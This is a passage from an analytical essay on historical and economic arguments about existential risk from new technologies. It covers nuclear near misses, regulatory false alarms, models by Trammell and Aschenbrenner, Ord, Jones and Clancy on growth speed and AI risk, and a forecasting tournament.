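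Thomas seems to be right, but this helps optimists less than they might hope. Even without an anthropic shadow, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 rules out only annual risks above 3.6%. The shadow hardly affected that calculation anyway, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them.

### Nuclear near misses

A count of wars leaves out those that nearly started. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The American crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm him down. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

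On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he could not be sure. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

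Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary in 1962, later said that luck had prevented a nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued more generally in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that in complex, fast-moving systems, small faults can combine in ways nobody planned for, and safety measures can introduce faults of their own. The 1979 alarm fits his argument, since it came from an exercise meant to prepare people for a real attack. The Americans then moved such tests to a separate site, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings.

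In 2017, the French political scientist Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known close calls and credited prudence and working safeguards instead. A false alarm has to get past several checks before anyone launches a weapon. Petrov had no launch authority, and if he had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors might still have waited for ground radar to confirm it. Leaders in a crisis also know what a nuclear war would do to their own countries and look hard for reasons not to start one.

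If 20 serious incidents each had a 5% chance of leading to war, there would still be about a 36% chance that all 20 ended peacefully. A record of near misses without war could therefore come from good safeguards or from moderate luck. The details of each case are more useful than the count. In 1979 officers caught an error by following a procedure designed for that purpose. The peaceful outcome on B-59 may have depended on which officer was aboard, which is much closer to luck. Tertrais is probably right that most of the famous incidents were several steps from war, but a single exception could have led to war.

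A new technology has no such history. People can learn from its near misses only after they start using it, and only if those involved report them.

### Warnings and false alarms

Sceptics often point out that past warnings of disaster have not come true. If most alarms turn out to be false, people have some reason to discount the next one.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested this claim against 88 alleged false alarms. They found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few works critical of regulation. Two of the researchers returned to the cases in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons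 from early warnings* (2013).

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed:

- the American campaign against swine flu in 1976
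- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on irradiated food
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease

The harm was mainly economic, although the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths. About a third of the 88 alarms concerned real risks, and the evidence for another third was still uncertain or disputed. The rest included alarms that regulators never acted on and cases where reducing one risk had increased another.

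In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objected that the researchers classified risks as "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical links as proven causes. He argued that by these criteria, even a risk that does not exist could count as real.

Hansen and Tickner's categories also cannot show whether a warning about a real risk was exaggerated. Their chapter counts acid rain as a real risk, which is fair. Critics of regulation had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests, and an American government assessment in 1996 found damage to some sensitive mountain forests but no known harm to most others.

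Their definition also excludes some alarms that most people would call false. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened many parents away from a good vaccine, but it does not count because regulators never acted on it. Mobile phones were among the undecided cases, but a review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded in 2024 that they probably do not cause brain cancer.

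Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored. Their sample cannot show this. They collected alleged false alarms in one search, while the agency's editors chose most of the other case studies because governments had ignored a warning. The review does support a narrower conclusion, that many of the cases critics of regulation list as false alarms are real risks or open questions.

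Forecasts that whole societies would collapse have done much worse. Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation for the 1970s. *Famine 1975!* (1967), by William and Paul Paddock, put India among the countries that food aid could not save. India's wheat harvest then rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new varieties. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years.

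Snow was wrong to call it certain, but his failure is only weak evidence against lower estimates. If the annual risk had been 5%, there would still have been a 60% chance of getting through those ten years safely. The famine forecasts, by contrast, failed because they left out what farmers and plant breeders would do. On the whole, warnings seem more reliable when they rest on a mechanism that scientists can measure, as with the ozone layer, than when they predict the collapse of a society by a particular date.

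Every past prediction that humanity would soon die out has also been wrong, but nobody would have survived to confirm a correct one. By Thomas's reasoning, these failures are still evidence against claims that extinction was nearly certain, but they are very weak evidence against an estimate of 1% a century.

### Electricity, the bomb or neither

Anyone who uses history to estimate the risk of a new general-purpose technology has to choose a reference class, which is the set of past technologies to compare it with. Optimists would naturally choose electricity, while critics would choose nuclear weapons.

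Neither reference class gives a precise estimate of the risk. Lipsey and Carlaw listed 24 general-purpose technologies, and none has destroyed the civilization that made it. By the same calculation as for nuclear war, that record rules out only a risk above about 12% for the next one, at 95% confidence. If the class contains only nuclear weapons, their record so far rules out only a risk above 95%.

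Comparing electricity with nuclear weapons is more useful for understanding why each has been survivable. Electricity has killed many people through shocks and fires, but each accident was small and visible, and engineers responded with fuses, insulation and wiring codes. Billions of people can use it safely because no single user can do much damage with it. A single user of nuclear weapons could kill millions, but the weapons require rare materials and large facilities, so only nine countries have them. A technology as widely available as electricity and as destructive as a nuclear weapon would have neither form of protection, and people could learn almost nothing about its risks from having survived the other two.

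*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about the future of AI are largely disagreements about the history of technology. The paper covers whether AI will transform society, not whether it will do harm, but people who disagree about its dangers also start from different readings of history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but thinks each new one builds on the last, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. The historian Henry Adams also believed in accelerating progress. In 1909, starting from the growth of coal extraction, he predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

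Fisher and Severini are right that people cannot decide which historical pattern to extend from technical knowledge alone. But the choice need not depend only on temperament, because researchers can test how much harm a single user could do with a particular system. An AI model that helps people write letters is like electricity in this respect. One that could guide a novice through making a germ that could cause a pandemic would be closer to Bostrom's easy bomb. A single general-purpose model might be able to do both.

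## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

Deutsch wants people to create knowledge faster and Andreessen measures the harm of delay in lives lost, while Mokyr worries that technology will move too fast for institutions. They disagree partly about whether speed makes a catastrophe more likely. Faster progress brings dangerous inventions sooner, but it also brings protective ones sooner and shortens the time people must live with a danger before they can deal with it.

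The most detailed case for faster progress is *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. They argue that faster technological development usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even when it temporarily raises the risk.

### Less time in danger

Cumulative risk, *X*, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The chance of never having a catastrophe is

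survival = e^(−*X*)

Suppose a society must pass through a dangerous stage in which the hazard rate is 1% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the cumulative hazard *X* is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%. If the society gets through in 25 years, *X* is 0.25 and the chance is 78%.

State risk is the risk a society faces for as long as it stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are the usual example, since there is a chance of war every year they exist. The state risk from each level is its annual hazard rate multiplied by the years spent there, so a society that moves through the levels twice as fast takes on half as much state risk.

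Speed helps even if the next stage is worse. Suppose that 50 years at 1% lead to 25 years at 2%, after which the danger is over. Halving the length of the milder stage has these effects:

| Path | Chance of surviving the first 50 years | Chance of surviving for good |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years at 1%, then 25 years at 2% | 61% | 37% |
| 25 years at 1%, then 25 years at 2% | 47% | 47% |

On the faster path, the danger would double a generation earlier. People living through that might well regret the hurry, although their descendants would have better odds. Someone who cared only about the next 50 years should prefer the slower path. In slides on *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

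The society also has to keep its lead. A boom that later reverses adds time at a more dangerous level without shortening the dangerous years still to come.

By the same reasoning, stopping technological progress would eventually be fatal. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is 37% after 1,000 years and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Reversing progress is no better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

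All this assumes that more advanced technology eventually brings the hazard rate down towards zero, and fast enough for *X* to be finite. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain at any steady pace of progress, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration cannot make it more probable. But acceleration can make it happen sooner. A society that stopped advancing at a hazard rate of 0.01% a year could expect to last 10,000 years, while one that quickly advanced to a permanent rate of 0.1% could expect to last only 1,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration could bring a catastrophe forward, but their main results concern whether one ever happens, not when.

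### Risk from the act of invention

Transition risk comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If humanity is going to make ten inventions that each have a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. That chance is the same whether the inventions take a decade or a millennium. Bostrom's urn works this way, because drawing the balls faster doesn't change their colors. The economist Charles Jones makes the same assumption in his models of dangerous growth.

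Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for other cases with an exponent, ζ (zeta). Risk per year rises with the speed of development raised to the power ζ, while the number of years falls in proportion to speed. Total transition risk is therefore proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1)

Faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1, and makes no difference if ζ is 1. A value above 1 seems plausible wherever researchers learn from mistakes. If ten laboratories run a dangerous experiment one after another, each can learn from the previous one's near miss, but they lose that chance if they all run it in the same week.

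Unlike a slowdown, a permanent halt prevents later inventions, so it is the safest course if all the risk is transition risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, combine the two kinds of risk and look for the growth rate that minimizes the total. They find that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below it, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

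There can be a best speed. Suppose, for example, that at normal speed a stage of development adds 0.10 to *X* through state risk and 0.05 through transition risk, and that ζ is 2. Doubling the speed then halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.200 | 0.025 | 80% |
| Normal | 0.100 | 0.050 | 86% |
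| 1.4 times normal | 0.071 | 0.070 | 87% |
| Double | 0.050 | 0.100 | 86% |
| Four times normal | 0.025 | 0.200 | 80% |

In this example, going four times as fast would be as dangerous as going at half speed. Some enthusiasts have missed the danger of going too fast. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the new version, tells executives that risk "is outrun". Yet it also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest growth rate can be finite, so a society can grow too fast. They show that the safest rate is above zero if there is any state risk. Nobody has measured either kind of risk well enough to tell whether the world is now growing faster or slower than that rate.

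When Aschenbrenner shared the first draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) on a forum, readers argued about whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk. One compared the question to whether it is better to walk or run through rain. He thought stopping growth would lower the hazard rate, because nobody would be inventing dangerous things. Starting from Ord's estimates, he guessed that a halt might cut the risk from human activity over a century from about 19% to between 0.3% and 4%, mainly by removing the risks from AI and unforeseen technologies.

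Trammell replied that most of that 19% comes from developments Ord expects later in the century. He supposed that the current rate might be 1% a century and guessed that about four-fifths of it came from existing dangers, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. Halting progress would then lower the rate only to 0.8%.

The two guesses are compatible. If both are roughly right, a permanent halt would avoid a large risk over the next hundred years but leave a small risk that continues indefinitely. At a risk of 0.8% a century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 8,600 years. That is longer than recorded history but very short for a species, so the case for a halt depends heavily on how much people value the distant future and whether they expect it ever to become safe.

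### Ord's lost year

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord considers the value of the whole future instead of the chance of survival. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything a year ahead of schedule, including science, the economy, institutions and moral norms. Because life is generally improving, each later year would be better than it would otherwise have been. Economists usually stop there, but Ord points out that humanity will end one day, and that the value of the burst depends on what determines when.

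Suppose the quality of life is 1 this year, 2 next year and so on, and that humanity is due to end after nine years. The total is 45. A burst of progress now means skipping the year worth 1:

- If the end comes on a fixed date, such as an asteroid impact, people live through years worth 2 to 10. The total is 54, a gain of 9.
- If progress itself brings the end, for instance through a final invention that kills everyone, the end also comes a year early. People live through years worth 2 to 9. The total is 44, a loss of 1.

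Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

He considers both kinds of ending plausible and notes that the gain from advancing progress can be much larger than the loss, so he does not conclude that advancing it is bad. In the example, advancing progress is worthwhile on average if there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. He objects that historians of progress have shown how much life has improved without asking whether the same process also brings the end closer, which is a fair criticism of the optimists' historical case.

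Ord's argument is consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. With state risk, a society that skips a year also avoids that year's danger. With transition risk that doesn't depend on speed, it still faces every dangerous invention, only sooner. Ord notes that this second case roughly matches his example of an end that progress brings forward. So the argument gives a reason to hurry only to someone who thinks most of the danger lies in existing arsenals rather than in inventions still to come.

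An economist could avoid Ord's problem by discounting the future, so that benefits count for more simply because they come sooner. Ord replies that the case for progress would then depend on society's impatience, a much weaker endorsement than its advocates want. He also distinguishes advancing progress from protecting it. Even if progress eventually brings about humanity's end, a world that keeps improving until then may be better than one that stagnates.

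### Why richer societies might be safer

The argument from state risk needs a reason to think the danger will pass. Without one, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit, people would be accelerating in "blind hope". Their reason is that safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety.

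Economists have long suggested that pollution gets worse as a country industrializes, then better once its people can afford to clean up. They call this upside-down U the environmental Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which the hazard rate first rises and then falls.

In their model, *A* is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume. A planner chooses *x*, the share of *A* that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things such as pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous processes. The hazard rate is

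δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how quickly technology raises the risk, and β measures how well sacrifices reduce it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. But if people keep their old level of consumption and put the whole gain into safety, *x* halves. That divides the hazard rate by four, so overall it falls by half. Because β is larger than α, growth can always buy more safety without anyone having to consume less.

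How much the planner spends depends on how people value consumption, *C* = *Ax*. The model uses a standard formula:

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

The higher γ (gamma) is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about a third as much to someone once their consumption doubles.

Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ is greater than 1. The planner spends on safety until the welfare lost by giving up another 1% of consumption equals the value of the added safety. When γ is above 1, that loss shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off, so the planner keeps reducing the hazard rate. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow for *X* to be finite. When γ is below 1, the hazard rate never falls below a certain positive level.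 Standard estimates of γ in macroeconomics lie between 1 and 2, which favors survival. But those estimates come from ordinary choices about saving and work, which are weak evidence of how a civilization would treat its own extinction.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with technology growing at 2% a year, γ at 1.5 and a current hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The hazard rate rises for about 25 more years and then falls, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. If technology jumped ten years ahead today, the hazard rate would immediately rise to about 0.12%, but the chance of survival would increase by about 0.7 percentage points.

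That is a small gain for ten years of progress, although even a small change in the odds of survival is worth a great deal if the future is long. The simulation is also less reassuring than the shape of the curve suggests, because in the long run the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year, taking more than 170 years to halve, and over nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took today's hazard rate from a well-known review of climate economics and chose the timing of the peak to make the illustration clear, so the dates are not forecasts.

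Slow growth can make a catastrophe as certain as no growth would. With the same parameters, if technology grew only in proportion to the fourth power of time, the hazard rate would keep falling, but a catastrophe would still be certain.

Policy strengthens the case for faster progress in two ways. The planner reaches the safer, richer years sooner, and the prospect of a better future makes it worth being more careful now. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy, describes the trade-off in an earlier version of the model, where faster progress makes each year more dangerous but leaves fewer years before people are rich enough to prioritize safety.

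Policy can also make faster progress safer when the risk comes from invention. If two dangerous experiments happen at once, a single period of costly precautions may cover both. Under standard assumptions about γ, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk even for some values of ζ above 1, provided society has already begun to pay for safety. This works for precautions such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which covers every laboratory in a city, but not for protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model exaggerates the effect and that they have not studied transition risk thoroughly.

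### Is the danger temporary?

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control its powers. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this period to be temporary. People who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising.

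Thorstad examines three reasons to expect otherwise. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that they say little about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Others hope that settling space will help, since colonies on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid. But natural risks are small, and a group able to kill everyone on Earth with an engineered disease could probably get it to Mars as well.

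Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments available, but he has several objections to the version Aschenbrenner published in 2020. That model attributes risk to how much people consume, while Thorstad argues that engineered diseases and rogue AI become more dangerous as knowledge advances, whatever people consume. He also points out that safety research can itself be dangerous. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one could do more harm than good.

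Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They are right about his consumption point, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly, but his point about asteroids still stands. They assume that giving up consumption always reduces the risk and that β remains larger than α however advanced technology becomes. If some future weapon were so cheap and so hard to defend against that no amount of spending could keep up, the risk curve would never turn down. The model therefore provides a coherent account of how the danger could pass, which was missing before, but it is not evidence that the danger will pass.

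### Rivals, treaties and the calendar

The model also assumes that one planner chooses the best policy for the whole world. In a comment that another reader quoted in Aschenbrenner's forum thread, existential risk researcher Carl Shulman objected that this assumes away "approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals, since the only possible target would be itself, and it would have prepared for COVID-19 after the SARS outbreak. Real governments bear only part of the harm from a global disaster, and they take risks because they fear falling behind their rivals. Shulman argued that this fear can drive dangerous spending no matter how rich a country becomes.

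How much this weakens the argument depends on the kind of failure. The first possibility is that governments simply undervalue safety. A country with 5% of the world's people might count only a twentieth of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe. If the planner in the simulation did the same, the chance of survival would fall from 65% to a few percent, by a rough calculation. But safety spending would still rise with wealth, so faster growth would still help.

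If Shulman is right and rivalry stops wealth from buying any safety, the hazard rate would keep rising with technology, and a catastrophe would be certain at any steady rate of growth. Acceleration would only make it happen sooner, a much larger version of Ord's lost year.

Acceleration does the most harm if safety improves with time rather than with wealth. Rival governments may need decades to build trust, negotiate a treaty and learn to enforce it, however fast their laboratories work. Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 2040 and an effective treaty in 2050, with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year in between. The chance of avoiding catastrophe until the treaty takes effect is about 90%. If faster research brings the technology forward to 2030 and the treaty still arrives in 2050, the chance falls to about 82%.

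Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example themselves. They suppose that the hazard rate is *Ax*, where *x* now stands for dangers that policy reduces on a fixed schedule:

*x* = 1/(1 + *t*)² and *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k*

Cumulative risk, *X*, is then 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1, and infinite otherwise. If *k* is 0.5, *X* is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows faster, so that *k* is 1.5, the chance is zero. The hazard rate still falls every year, but too slowly to keep *X* finite, so someone who looked only at the yearly risk could easily conclude, wrongly, that survival was likely.

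Kokotajlo's proposal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade makes most sense if preparation depends mainly on time. If preparation depends mainly on money and better tools, much of the delay would be wasted. Safety work probably needs both. Better laboratories speed up vaccine development, but a ban on biological weapons depends on governments willing to agree and inspectors they trust. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove their simplest result for balanced acceleration, so it would not cover a program that sped up laboratories but left diplomacy at its old pace.

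They accept that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of speed, and they cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that finds current policy far from optimal. They reply that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefit of getting richer sooner. That is correct within their model, but Shulman expects failure of that kind. Countries many times richer than they were in 1945 still keep thousands of nuclear warheads.

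Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not oppose regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They note that Andreessen's manifesto might be read as a claim that regulation should never be very strict, and they say that nothing in their paper supports this.

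## How much catastrophic risk the gains could justify

Königs judged that a technology with a 20% chance of causing extinction warrants pessimism, but he did not say how small the chance would have to be to no longer warrant it. Several economists have tried to calculate this threshold by putting a value on human life, estimating how much a technology would raise incomes and lengthen lives, and looking for the risk at which the gains and losses balance.

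### When to stop using a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. But each year of using the AI also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones asked how long people should keep using it.

Let *g* be the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction and *T* the number of years of use. The chance of survival is e^(−δ*T*), and the survivors consume *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*) each year from then on. If *u*(*c*) is a person's wellbeing from a year at that level, and death counts as zero, expected wellbeing is proportional to

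e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

Another year of use brings a chance δ of losing *u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by *gc*, and each extra unit of consumption adds *u*′(*c*) to wellbeing. People should stop when the expected loss, δ*u*(*c*), equals the gain, *gcu*′(*c*). Rearranging gives the stopping rule:

*u*(*c*) / (*c* *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly $250,000 for each remaining year of a 40-year-old's life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, for the same reasons that make safety a luxury.

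If the risk is 1% a year, *g*/δ is 10, and people should use the AI until the ratio has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, the parameter from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model that economists call the coefficient of risk aversion:

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
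| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so a 55-fold rise would justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, the average American already gets 6 units a year and could never get more than 7, so further growth can justify little risk. When γ is 1.5, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, Jones's rule permits a total risk of about 8%.

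If the risk is 2% a year, *g*/δ is only 5. The ratio is already higher than that, so people should stop at once, whatever γ is. With log utility, doubling the yearly risk therefore cuts the best period of use from 40 years to none. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

The estimated value of life is also less reliable than it looks. Economists infer it, like γ, from everyday choices, such as the extra pay workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs, where the risk of death is far below one in three.

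### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment people adopt the AI. If they refuse it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. If they adopt it and survive, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. The AI may also halve mortality, so that people live for 200 years on average. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking in each case:

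| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption would raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7, which would justify at most a one-in-seven risk. Ordinary growth would eventually bring most of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

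Longer lives matter much more because extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Someone who might die of cancer or of an AI disaster cares mainly about the total chance of dying, so a large cut in one risk can make up for a large rise in the other.

But these high figures depend on the model's assumption that people who refuse the AI give up the longer lives forever. Suppose they could instead wait ten years and then adopt a safe version. Counting only years of life, and giving later years full weight, a person who waits can expect about 190 years, compared with 200 from a safe AI now. Adopting immediately is then better only if the risk is below about 5%. If the alternative were never to adopt it, a risk of up to 50% would be worth taking by the same calculation.

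Avoiding a ten-year delay to AI justifies only about a tenth of the catastrophic risk that avoiding a permanent ban would, which limits Andreessen's argument that slowing AI causes deaths. Jones accepts that waiting may be best for as long as the risk can still be reduced.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that companies will develop advanced AI and asked what people should pay to make it safer. He started from 2020, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting economic activity in response to COVID-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per capita.

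How much people should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and at most half of that risk is avoidable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. It is then best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very low or the spending did little good. All these figures count only people alive today. Including one future generation as large as the present population raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%.

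Nobody knows how much safety a dollar buys, so these percentages are too uncertain to use as a budget. But they show that even someone who cares nothing for future generations could have good reason to pay for safety. In his October slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) said a much smaller sum, about $100 billion or a third of 1% of American GDP, was easy to justify. He thinks AI companies spend too little because they do not bear the risk they impose on everyone else, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

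### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighed the benefits of science as a whole against the danger of engineered viruses. He compared the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause would leave people slightly poorer and less healthy in later decades, but it would also delay by a year the "time of perils", when small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature.

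He introduces the trade-off with a parent who cares equally about a child and a future grandchild. Let *d* be the extra chance each year that the child dies in an engineered pandemic. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so a year of science puts two lives at risk and costs 2*d* of a lifetime's wellbeing. The benefits take decades to arrive, so only the grandchild gets them. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The two sides balance when

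2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%, so *d* ≈ 0.19%

His full models include population growth, the slow spread of inventions and a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide. These additions barely change the break-even, which is about 0.15% in the simpler model and 0.13% in the one he prefers, which forecasts health more realistically. With eight billion people, 0.15% means 12 million extra deaths every year.

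Forecasters expect far fewer deaths. Clancy used forecasts from superforecasters, who have an excellent record in short-term forecasting contests, and from biosecurity experts. He derived an extra mortality of 0.0021% a year, or about 170,000 deaths, from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385%, or about 3 million, from the experts'. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The return is still 68 times with the superforecasters' figure and 48 times with the experts'.

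Extinction changes the result because it would also destroy everything that later generations might have had. Clancy therefore asked how much the long-run future would have to be worth before a pause became the better choice. He measured its value in years of the whole world's present wellbeing:

| Forecasters | Extra yearly chance of extinction | Value of the future above which a pause is better |
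|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | About 19,000 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.02286% | About 95 years |

Clancy's figures imply that, if the experts are right about mortality, a year of science is worth about eight days of the world's present wellbeing. A 0.02286% chance of losing 95 years of that wellbeing is an expected loss of about the same size. Most people probably hope civilization has more than 95 good years ahead, so if they accept the experts' forecasts, they should not want faster science. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, a pause makes sense only for someone who values the distant future very highly.

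Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are right. Even if they are wrong, he sees a 50% chance that scientists have already published the dangerous knowledge, so a pause would come too late. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would lower the risk by bringing protection sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the danger.

A 6% chance of faster science making extinction more likely could still justify a pause if the future is valuable enough, as Clancy admits. But he gives the same 6% chance to the opposite case, in which the experts are right and faster science makes extinction less likely, so his odds do not clearly favor a pause. He recommends funding faster science and pandemic protection as separate goals. That is sensible for most research, but less so for work that makes viruses more dangerous, which he treats as an exception.

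### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Clancy's forecasts come from a contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and finally they let each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

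Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded participants for explaining their views persuasively and correctly predicting what others would say.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the risk of a catastrophe at 20%. For superforecasters, the medians were 1% and 9%. A catastrophe was defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

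In Clancy's inputs, the experts' figure is about 20 times the superforecasters' for extra mortality and about 140 times for extinction. The groups' direct forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 were much closer, at 10.25% for the experts and 4% for the superforecasters. The groups disagreed far more about the deadliest pandemics, and Clancy had to make several assumptions to turn their answers into yearly risks. Only 14 of the participants were biosecurity experts, so a few people could have shifted the experts' median considerably.

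Four months of argument hardly changed any participant's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where they would never be embarrassed by the outcome.

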